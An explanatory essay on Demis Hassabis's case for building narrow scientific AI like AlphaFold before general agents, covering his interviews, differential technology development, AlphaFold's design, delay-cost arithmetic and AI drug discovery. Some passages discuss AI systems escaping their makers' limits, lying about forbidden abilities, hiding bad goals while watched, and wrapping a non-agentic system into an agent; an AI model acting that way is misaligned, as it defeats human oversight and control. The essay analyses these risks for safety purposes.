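# Demis Hassabis's case for scientific AI like AlphaFold before general agents

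## What has Hassabis argued, and what has he not?

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind became known for game-playing programs, especially AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis then turned to biology with AlphaFold, a family of systems that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. He and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, according to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*. Hassabis also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns the company.

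In interviews since 2025 Hassabis has said that he would have preferred researchers to develop general AI slowly, in the laboratory, while specialised systems like AlphaFold provided cures and discoveries for everyone else. His position is awkward because until August 2026 he ran Google DeepMind, which builds the general-purpose model Gemini, so he helped to lead the race he regrets. He has never proposed giving up general AI, which he has worked towards all his life.

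Narrow scientific AI here means a system that is built for one scientific task, such as predicting protein structures, and can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Hassabis is strict about the full range ("And I mean all", he says in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*). A general agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and takes actions to pursue goals with little human direction. An agent can fall well short of AGI, and Hassabis thinks the world is already entering an era of agents.

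### From a passing remark to a plan

Hassabis was urging caution before he made his argument about AlphaFold. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a dig at an old Facebook motto. The remark is about the speed of development and doesn't address which systems anyone should build.

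The idea of a separate route came from the journalist Ezra Klein, who interviewed Hassabis in July 2023. In *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity’s Hardest Problems. It Already Has*, Klein asked what would happen if developers built AI for problems like clean energy and drug discovery instead of systems that mimic humans. The episode's description uses Klein's phrase for this, "an alternative pathway for A.I. development". According to a listener's notes on the conversation, Hassabis was less inclined to choose. In these notes, he says that one general system remains DeepMind's final goal and that people can benefit from specialised AI before it arrives. He expects general systems to use specialised ones as tools for a while and eventually to absorb their abilities.

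In *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from late February 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis, if AGI is ten or twenty years off, "why not just wait for the AGI to do it for you?" Hassabis answered that nobody knows how long AGI will take, and that DeepMind had believed from its early days that AI could do the world a great deal of good before then. He gave AlphaFold as an example. He also argued that practical problems test a lab's methods. A team that works only to its own internal measures can drift away from anything people care about, while real applications show whether its systems scale or need to learn from less data. On this account, work like AlphaFold also helps a lab build AGI.

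The remark closest to his later position came in the last minutes. He said that the public's appetite for chatbots had surprised almost everyone, and that without it DeepMind would have made "more specialized systems built off of the main track", like AlphaFold and AlphaGo. The main track was general AI. General assistants would have followed in a few years, he said, and the public would perhaps have started paying attention then. He was describing what DeepMind would have done and did not say that it would have been better, though he did call the new environment more chaotic, and the remark can sound regretful.

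Hassabis stated this preference about a year and a half later, in an interview with Steve Rose that the Guardian published on 4 August 2025. He said that if he had had his way, he would have "left AI in the lab for longer" and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that", words that Cleo Abram later read back to him in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. Megan Crouse (2025) paraphrased the remark similarly in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’* the day after the Guardian ran it.

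Hassabis also said, according to Crouse's report, that leading labs had systems comparable to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held them back because of flaws such as hallucination, where a model produces confident falsehoods. He took this as a lesson that "you can be a bit too close to your own technology". So chatbots stayed in the lab partly because their developers underrated how useful they were. One can still wish they had stayed there longer, but this account makes it harder to believe that DeepMind had a settled policy of keeping them there for safety, which ChatGPT then ended.

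At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so" and added that it was "always my dream" that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. The exchange appears in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a New Savanna blog post that takes it from Robert Wright's newsletter.

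Hassabis made this argument most fully in his interview with Abram, published on 7 April 2026. She asked what the world had gained and lost when AI turned from research to products. He said that, given how transformative AGI may be, the best scientists would "in my ideal world" work together on its last stages, in an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and make sure they understood each step. He thought this might take a decade or even two longer. People would still benefit in the meantime, because developers could use the general algorithms from AGI research in systems like AlphaFold, which serves "a specific purpose and only that purpose". He imagined many AlphaFolds and many Isomorphics leading to cures for cancer, or maybe new energy sources or materials. He added that he is still doing this part of the plan.

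A decade or two is long compared with his forecasts for AGI. In June 2026 he predicted it in three to five years, and by October in two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Wall Street Journal. Adding a decade or two to the October forecast would put AGI between 2038 and 2049 on the careful route.

His explanation of why things went otherwise is mostly technical. He and his colleagues had expected to need perhaps one, two or three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language and abstract concepts. But transformers, a neural-network design from Google researchers, turned out to be enough when combined with some reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI scaled up such a system and released it as something like a research experiment, and it went viral. The labs now face what he called a "ferocious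 commercial pressure race", as well as the rivalry between the United States and China.

The plan therefore depended on Hassabis's forecast of how hard language would be. If he had been right, narrow systems would have been the best AI available for years, and no lab would have had a good chatbot to release. Part of his regret is that the forecast was wrong, and no lab's policy could have changed that.

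Hassabis also saw benefits in the way AI has actually developed. Progress is faster, the public can use systems perhaps three to six months behind the ones in the labs, and people can get used to AI gradually instead of meeting AGI all at once. Millions of users also find faults that in-house testers miss. A plan that puts narrow science first provides little of this, since looking up a protein structure doesn't teach people what it is like to deal with a general system. "It's not the way I dreamed about", he told Abram, and then called himself a "pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as he finds it.

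Since then he has often discussed the race and possible remedies. In June 2026, in a conversation hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom. In July he called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown, as Semafor reported. By October he was warning that lawmakers who rush will almost certainly get the rules wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. These positions don't quite contradict each other, but because he expects AGI in two or three years, they leave little time between acting too soon and acting too late.

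Hassabis expressed both of his commitments in the August memos in Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He told staff, as he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind, that AGI felt "close at hand" and that the first use of AI should be to improve human health. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that the company had "all the ingredients to lead from here".

### What he has not argued

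DeepMind's founding motto reverses the order of the plan Hassabis gave Abram. In a Cambridge lecture in March 2025, he said step one was to solve artificial intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". He repeated the motto to the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. Taken literally, it puts most of science after AGI. The motto is consistent with the AlphaFold argument if narrow systems are early results of step one, which seems to be how he thinks of them. But those results depend on the larger effort to solve AI. Anyone who wants more AlphaFolds and slower AGI has to separate two kinds of work that Hassabis has always combined.

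Hassabis also does not value narrow AI for its own sake. In the Abram interview, he recalled being dissatisfied with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. It could not play tic-tac-toe, and he did not feel that it was "proper AI". He told Patel that DeepMind had always bet on "generality and learning".

In 2024 he did not present narrow AI as the safer path either. Patel asked him what it would take to align a system smarter than a human, or make it reliably do what people intend. He mentioned narrow AI once in his answer, as a tool to help scientists analyse and summarise what a more general system is doing. His other suggestions were about the general system itself, such as testing whether it can deceive people and experimenting on it in secure simulations. He did say that developers should ideally pause if a model did something dangerous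 and unexpected, such as lying about a forbidden ability. But he also said "we've got to push scaling as hard as we can", meaning train larger models with more data and computing power. About half of DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into new inventions. Nothing in the interview suggested that he wished for an extra decade.

Even in 2026, safety in Hassabis's plan comes from scientists building AGI slowly and together, while narrow systems supply benefits. He did tell Abram that he worries about AI "going rogue" as agents become more capable and autonomous. One could easily infer that AlphaFold carries less of that risk, because it predicts structures and takes no actions in the world, but he did not draw that inference himself.

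And he has not said that DeepMind should have slowed down alone. Chang's question at Davos already assumed that everyone else would stop.

### The argument in premises

Together these statements amount to a case for differential development: speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a better order. Hassabis has not set out this argument formally, but it can fairly be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion.

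1. AGI is dangerous enough to deserve slow work. When Hassabis explains the need for care he tends to speak of how enormous the change will be, but he named two dangers to Abram: people who turn the technology to harmful ends, and AI systems that get past the limits their makers set.

2. Narrow scientific systems can deliver much of the benefit sooner. This is the premise he has held longest, and AlphaFold is his evidence for it. Cures for cancer are so far a hope.

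3. Those benefits make slowness affordable. He comes near to saying this when he says that people need not wait for AGI. The premise holds only if the benefits that do have to wait are not too large, and his own hopes for AGI make trouble here. He told Abram that within fifty years a world with AGI could cure terrible diseases, give people much longer lives and have nearly free clean energy. The more of this that only AGI can provide, the more a delay of ten or twenty years costs, and the more the narrow systems must achieve to make up for it.

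4. Developers could therefore have taken their time. The premises show at most that waiting would have been worth its price. Whether anyone was able to wait is a separate matter, because of race dynamics, the pressure on each company or country to move faster because its rivals will not wait. In Hassabis's own account of 2022, several labs had a chatbot and one of them released it. To get from "we could afford to wait" to "we could have waited", the argument needs a further premise: that the other labs would have held back too, or that success with narrow systems would have weakened their reasons to hurry.

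## Why might narrow scientific AI be a safer place to start?

Hassabis's plan assumes that narrow scientific systems are safer to build first. He has given little argument for this, so the case has to come from writing on differential development and from how AlphaFold works. Describing his plan as "differential development" is an interpretation. He doesn't use the term in his interviews with Patel or Abram, though he comes close to the idea in both.

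### Changing the order of inventions

The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people had more control over the speed and order in which technologies develop. They should "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons.

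Bostrom's paper is an awkward precedent for the AlphaFold argument because it also lists superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early. He granted that superintelligence has dangers, but thought people would have to face them "at some point no matter what", and that having it early would help reduce a wide range of other risks. If AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, delaying it gains nothing. A supporter of Hassabis has to reply that the danger falls if scientists use the extra years to learn how their systems work, which is the purpose of his CERN-like effort.

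Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They point out that to use it, someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. They offer the approach as one perspective among others and do not claim that it replaces broader governance. A later journal article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gives a similar approach a new name.

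Sandbrink and colleagues want to advance safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, explains these terms in a chapter based partly on the paper (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with a power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing that technology, as vaccines do against a dangerous pathogen. Substitutes provide the same benefits at less risk, as solar power can in place of fossil fuels.

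AlphaFold fits best as a substitute because it supplies some of the discoveries that people want AGI for, but does not make AGI safer or protect anyone from it. It is a very partial substitute, since protein structures are a small part of what AGI might provide. When Sandberg applies the principle to AI, he instead recommends faster progress on methods for making powerful AI safe, so that they are ready before it arrives. Hassabis's plan needs that work too, because a substitute is only a stopgap until AGI arrives.

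### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a 2020 contest in which teams predicted protein structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids and predicts where the atoms end up. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it does this.

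1. **Related sequences.** The program searches databases for similar proteins, many of them from other organisms, and lines them up so that matching residues share a column. If the residues in two columns tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to suit the other. The program can also use a few known structures of related proteins as templates.

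2. **Attention layers.** A neural network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues, which encodes how the two relate in space. Attention is an operation that weighs which other entries matter when the network updates a given one. Each table informs the other through 48 blocks of layers. The network also considers residues in threes, because distances have to be consistent: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.

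3. **Structure module.** This part turns the tables into a shape. It starts with all the residues at one point, facing the same way, and then moves and rotates each one separately. It can break the chain while it does so, which lets it adjust every region at once.

4. **Recycling.** The network feeds its result back through the same layers several times and refines it.

5. **Output.** The program returns three-dimensional coordinates for all the atoms except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each residue, so a biologist can see which regions to trust.

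DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. The network predicted a structure, and the training program measured how far the atoms were from their true positions and adjusted the network to reduce the error. The team also had an early version predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the experimental structures. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. In the contest, the median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

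### What AlphaFold lacks

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into three properties that come in degrees: goal-directedness, affordances (the actions open to a system) and intelligence (which includes knowledge). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

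AlphaFold 2 has very little of any of them. A chess program is goal-directed, on their account, because it prefers winning to losing. AlphaFold was trained to make accurate predictions and has no such preference about what shape a protein turns out to have. Its only action is to return coordinates, which people then use or ignore. It has information about sequences and shapes but none about people, money or computer security, so it lacks what it would need to plan to deceive anyone.

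This case is strong for AlphaFold but weaker for narrow AI in general. AlphaGo is also narrow, yet it plans ahead to win. It is harmless because its model covers only Go and it can only place stones. A self-driving car is a narrow agent too, but it acts among pedestrians and can hurt them. Bengio and colleagues say that narrow training reduces the risks of agency but doesn't eliminate them.

Even getting from AlphaFold to cures requires systems that optimise for a goal, because drug design involves more goal-seeking than structure prediction does. In the process Hassabis described to Abram, an AI system designs a compound, and other predictions estimate how tightly it binds to the target protein and whether it also binds to any of the other 20,000 or so proteins in the body. The system then changes the compound and tries again, and chemists test only the final candidates in the laboratory.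 This process resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaFold 2 because it searches for the best option. It is still a long way from a general agent, since the search deals only with molecules on a computer and people choose the target.

AlphaFold's narrowness also does not protect anyone from a general agent that uses it as a tool, because the agent still has its own goals and powers.

### Tools that know everything

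AlphaFold is a tool AI, which answers questions or produces outputs for people to use and does not act on its own. Tool AI can also be broad. Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would know about the whole world, unlike the narrow systems Hassabis has in mind.

Their design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system would have no lasting goals and no memory of its own between questions, and it would output only probabilities. Bengio and colleagues see three uses for it: helping scientists, checking AI agents' proposed actions and blocking dangerous ones, and helping to develop more advanced AI safely.

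A Scientist AI could do far more than a collection of AlphaFolds because it could propose theories and help design experiments in any field, but this breadth also makes it easier to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. They would use more copies of the system to screen for dangerous requests, and they stress that technical safeguards also need the support of laws and treaties. Nobody can turn AlphaFold 2 into an agent this way, since repeated questions produce only more protein structures. AlphaFold also already works, whereas the full Scientist AI was a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published it.

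A developer can widen a narrow scientific tool quite a lot before it begins to look like a general system. According to the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, AlphaFold 2 is suitable only for predicting protein structures, while AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. This wider range makes AlphaFold 3 more useful for drug discovery without giving it goals or knowledge of human affairs.

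### What a delay costs

Even if narrow systems are safer, society still has to decide whether to wait for AGI. A simple calculation shows what that decision depends on, though its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

Say AGI would bring a benefit B each year, and narrow systems can supply a fraction f of it in the meantime. A delay of d years then costs (1 − f)dB. Say the delay also reduces the chance of a catastrophe by p, and the catastrophe would cost L. The expected gain is pL, so the delay pays if

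pL > (1 − f)dB.

Suppose AGI is delayed by ten years and a catastrophe would destroy as much value as a thousand years of AGI's benefits, so that L = 1,000B. If narrow systems supply none of those benefits in the meantime, the delay forgoes 10B and is worthwhile if p is above 1%. If they supply 30%, the loss from delay falls to 7B and the threshold for p to 0.7%. Hassabis spoke of a decade or even two, and over twenty years the thresholds double to 2% and 1.4%.

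In the ten-year case, narrow systems affect whether the delay is worthwhile only if p is between 0.7% and 1%. Someone who thinks careful work would cut the risk by five percentage points should favor the delay even without AlphaFold. If the reduction is only a tenth of a point, the delay is worthwhile only if narrow systems can supply more than 90% of what AGI would. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about p, and AlphaFold's success provides little evidence about its value.

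The calculation also leaves out Bostrom's reason for wanting superintelligence early. In the version Sandberg reports, a safe superintelligence might remove other dangers the world already faces, so every year of waiting carries its own risk. Suppose AGI would remove a 0.05% yearly chance of an equally bad catastrophe from some other cause. Ten years of delay would then raise the threshold from 0.7% to 1.2%, which more than cancels the help from the narrow systems. The argument assumes that AGI turns out well, and Sandberg notes that AI safety researchers still dispute it.

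The variable f affects only how much society would lose from a delay. Benefits from narrow AI reduce that loss, but they don't cause a delay. Bengio and colleagues hope that safer ways of obtaining AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on rules, but that is a separate claim about politics.

### Misuse without an agent

Even a system that doesn't act on its own can be dangerous if a person uses it to do harm. In 2024, when Patel asked how labs could keep their models from being stolen and misused, Hassabis distinguished general-purpose models from systems like AlphaFold. He said DeepMind had published AlphaFold and many other systems openly, and he called himself a strong supporter of open science. But he wanted to know how anyone would stop criminals or hostile states from repurposing general-purpose models, and he had not heard a convincing answer.

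A general model can help with almost any project, good or bad, whereas AlphaFold helps only with projects that need protein structures. But some of those projects could be harmful. *Targeting the Undruggable*, a review of AI-designed cancer drugs, explains that researchers who design new proteins use AlphaFold to check whether a design is likely to fold as they intend. Similar knowledge can be used to cause harm, and a tool that helps chemists avoid toxic compounds has to contain information about what makes them toxic. Bengio and colleagues include the design of biological weapons among the possible misuses of their own non-agentic system. Sandberg expects AI and laboratory automation to put dangerous biology within reach of more people.

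Someone with a harmful design still needs materials, equipment and skill to make it, which gives governments and suppliers a chance to intervene. Sandberg suggests better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This is differential development within biology, and it makes "more AlphaFolds" too broad a policy. Vaccine design and DNA screening deserve more support, while some other biological tools may need restricted access or a later release. The decision to release a program openly is especially important here, because the developer can't recall it once others have copied it.

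In the illustrative calculation, even a small risk of misuse could cancel the benefit of the extra narrow systems. If they raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe of size L by 0.03%, the expected loss would be 0.3B a year, equal to their assumed contribution at f = 0.3. Only the additional risk counts, since people would build many of these tools anyway, and AGI might make the same misuse easier. Misuse is still a serious objection in biology, the field Hassabis cares about most.

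### What developers miss in the lab

The other objection is that early release has benefits. Hassabis acknowledged to Abram in April 2026 that it lets the public adjust gradually and millions of users test the systems. He added that developers can't fully understand their systems without that testing. This is a large concession, because the purpose of the slow route is to understand each step before taking the next.

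He had leaned the other way in 2024, when he told Patel that developers should avoid "live A/B testing out in the world", or experimenting on the public, with such consequential systems. Yet in the same interview he welcomed the way the chatbots' popularity had alerted governments and others to what was coming and helped to start an international conversation, including the safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. A decade of work on predicting protein structures would probably not have had the same effect.

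Public testing also has limits. Users readily find faults such as invented facts and misread instructions, but they are much less likely to detect a system that behaves well because it is being watched. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with bad goals would have reason to hide them until it was strong enough to act. Outside experts could make up for some of the testing lost without a public launch. Hassabis told Patel that independent academics and government safety institutes should probe the models. They could do this in a laboratory, though it would not give ordinary people any practice in living with AI.

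These losses are part of p, which must measure the delay's net effect on the risk. If scientists learned a great deal from ten years in the laboratory, p could be large even after subtracting what the public would have found. But if those years mostly left the world unprepared for AGI, p would be negative, and no number of systems like AlphaFold would make the delay worthwhile.

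## How much can narrow scientific AI deliver without general agents?

The share of AGI's benefits that narrow systems can supply depends first on how many problems suit them. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) write that DeepMind looks for problems that have far too many possible answers to try one by one, but for which data or a simulator can teach a system which answers are plausible. The problem also needs a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a molecule.

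Protein folding met these conditions. Hassabis estimates that an average protein could take about 10^300 shapes. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over thirty or forty years, using expensive equipment, and he says this was "just about enough data". Few fields have an archive like that, so a lab that wants to build a similar system in another field may have to wait for other people's measurements or pay for its own.

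A usable objective can be hard to find too. Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that scientists can usually specify the goal they are after. Predicting a storm's path and slowing Alzheimer's disease are both clear goals, but no program can yet calculate whether a compound will slow the disease, so a system can't use that goal to guide its search.

Hassabis also told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science", and that AI could not yet do it. He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Narrow systems don't attempt this, because their makers choose the question. That didn't matter for proteins, since biologists had been asking the question for fifty years.

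### Proteins, genomes and hurricanes

At the CASP14 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main accuracy measure. The organisers informally considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result. DeepMind then spent a year predicting structures for about 200 million proteins, more than a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined, and published them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. More than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold.

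It is hard to tell how much researchers have gained from AlphaFold. Google DeepMind's five-year review of AlphaFold cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. The study is observational, so part of the difference may come from the kind of laboratory that adopts new tools early. Developing a cure also takes much more work than determining a protein's structure.

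AlphaFold 2 also gives only a static picture of a protein, although proteins move. AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules interact in pairs, but Hassabis points out that a living cell has cascades of interactions among many molecules. For over twenty years he has wanted to simulate a whole cell, perhaps starting with yeast, so that biologists could explore on a computer and confirm their findings in the laboratory.

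AlphaGenome, which DeepMind announced in June 2025, applies a similar approach to DNA. It takes a stretch of up to a million letters and predicts how cells will use it, for example how active the genes will be in different tissues. A geneticist can change one letter and see how the prediction changes. This helps with the roughly 98% of the genome that doesn't code for proteins, where many disease-linked variants lie. AlphaGenome doesn't predict whether a particular person will fall ill, which also depends on development and environment.

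DeepMind's hurricane model has the most direct benefit of the three. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in November 2026 in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. DeepMind published the model in Nature that August, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. According to the meteorologist Michael Lowry, through early September it predicted the 2026 storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days.

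An extra day of warning is worth a lot to a coastal city. People could benefit almost at once because forecasters already had a system for issuing warnings and only needed better predictions to put into it. Medicine, the test Hassabis chose, is much harder.

### From structures to medicines

Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November, the two largest biotech investments that year, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026). Its technology has moved on from AlphaFold. In February 2026 it published a technical report on IsoDDE, its drug design engine, which predicts how a small molecule will sit in a protein and how tightly it will bind. IsoDDE can also find "cryptic" pockets, where a drug could bind but which don't show when the protein is on its own.

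On the most demanding test, which used structures unlike anything in the training data, IsoDDE placed the molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar structures. This is a real advance for chemists who work on little-studied proteins, but they still have a lot of laboratory work to do because the tool is wrong about half the time on hard cases.

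By mid-November 2026 Isomorphic had not announced a human trial. In 2025 Hassabis said he expected trials by the end of that year, according to AI Directory. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. In November he would not give Bloomberg a new target, according to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*. He said the company was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027, which leaves unclear whether the company has applied to start a trial. Isomorphic has more than 20 drug programmes, and Hassabis wants a platform that can produce "hundreds of drugs a year".

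Delays are common in drug development and don't show that the approach has failed. But because of them, the company closest to Hassabis's plan cannot yet show that its drugs work in people, five years after he founded it.

In an interview with Dunn, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic and AI’s future*, Hassabis said that making drug discovery about ten times faster would take "half a dozen more AlphaFold-level breakthroughs". A protein structure shows chemists their target, but they still have to find a compound that binds to it, reaches the right tissue, stays in the body long enough and isn't toxic to the patient. Hassabis expects an engine for all of this in five to ten years, according to Hvylya, and he acknowledges that clinical trials are a harder problem.

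Most of the failures come in those trials, usually because the drug doesn't help. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* describes a sample of drugs that failed in clinical development, 57% of them for lack of efficacy and 17% for safety. A compound can bind perfectly to its target and still do nothing for the patient if the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought.

AI has so far helped more with drug safety than with efficacy. A 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, as summarised by the blogger Dubach, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, compared with a historical 40–65%. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, and this is similar to the rate for other drugs.

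Some rough arithmetic shows why phase 2 matters so much. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US Food and Drug Administration's estimates: about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25–30% through phase 3. Multiplied together, these leave 6 or 7 drugs out of every 100 that enter trials. Raising the phase 1 rate to 85% leaves 7 or 8. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead leaves 12 to 14. (The FDA's phase 1 rate is higher than the historical range Jayatunga used, so the gain from safer molecules could be somewhat larger than this.)

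Hassabis could reply that a platform producing hundreds of candidates a year can still succeed if most of them fail. That is partly right, since even 6% of several hundred would be a lot of new medicines by today's standards. But each candidate needs patients, doctors and money for its trials, and cheaper design doesn't increase the supply of those.

No regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Even that may not count, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people in the industry disagree about how much AI must contribute for a drug to be called AI-designed.

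### Could AI end disease in a decade?

In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". In September he told Bloomberg, in *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), that he would like drug discovery to take months instead of years. These claims are very different, because discovery happens before trials and could become almost instant without ending any disease by 2035.

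The chemist Derek Lowe, who blogs about the drug industry for Science, had made the main objection three years earlier in a Chemistry World column called *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery*. He argued that drug projects fail in the clinic because researchers picked the wrong target or because the drug does some unforeseen harm. Knowing a protein's structure helps with neither problem, and projects seldom fail for lack of one. The column is a little dated as a criticism of Isomorphic, because IsoDDE does much more than predict structures. But phase 2 failure rates suggest Lowe was right that wrong targets and unforeseen harm are the larger problem.

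Other scientists doubt that biology is predictable enough. The biologist Claus Wilke writes in a blog post that "we still can't predict much of anything in biology". Dattani and Trefethen discuss his post in *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, a podcast on whether AI could cure all disease in ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, met similar resistance in November 2026 after telling investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible.

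The length of clinical trials alone makes a decade look very short. By the FDA's figures, the three phases take roughly two to seven years in total. To end disease by 2035, companies would need to have treatments for every disease in trials by about 2033 if the trials were as fast as possible, or by 2028 if they were slow. Much of that time is deliberate. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist at the University of North Texas Health Science Center, told Fortune (2025) that drug development has intentional bottlenecks to make sure that drugs are safe and effective.

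Hassabis may have become more careful about dates. At Google's I/O conference in May 2026, he spoke of "one day solving all disease", according to Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"*.

All this makes a quick end to disease less likely, but it is a weaker argument against putting narrow systems first, because a drug designed by a general agent has to go through the same trials. If trials are what holds medicine back, AGI would also deliver its cures slowly, and people would lose less by waiting for it. General AI could still have a large advantage in working out which targets cause a disease, because that means connecting evidence from genetics, patient records and thousands of papers, with no single quantity to optimise. That task is close to what Hassabis calls asking the right question.

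### What general models have done since

General models have meanwhile achieved results in mathematics that narrow systems had not come near. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's general model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

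Hassabis had mentioned this problem to Manyika as an example of a question that AI could not have thought of. He considered coming up with a beautiful conjecture much harder than solving one. Claude has now helped to solve the problem, but Bernhard Riemann posed it.

Matrix multiplication allows a closer comparison, because DeepMind had already built a narrow system for it. AlphaTensor, from 2022, treated the search for faster methods as a game. Its best-known discovery was a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Applied repeatedly to n-by-n matrices, that method takes about n^2.78 steps, since log 47 / log 4 ≈ 2.78. Mathematicians already had theoretical methods that took about n^2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, by Andreas Maier, explains an AI-generated proof,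 released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the true exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. AlphaTensor could find faster methods but could not prove that no better one exists.

General models can also work on far more problems. Hassabis told Scientific American that AlphaFold took five or six years of work before CASP14, and it solved one problem, though a very important one. In October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, all from a single unreleased model. Its staff had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

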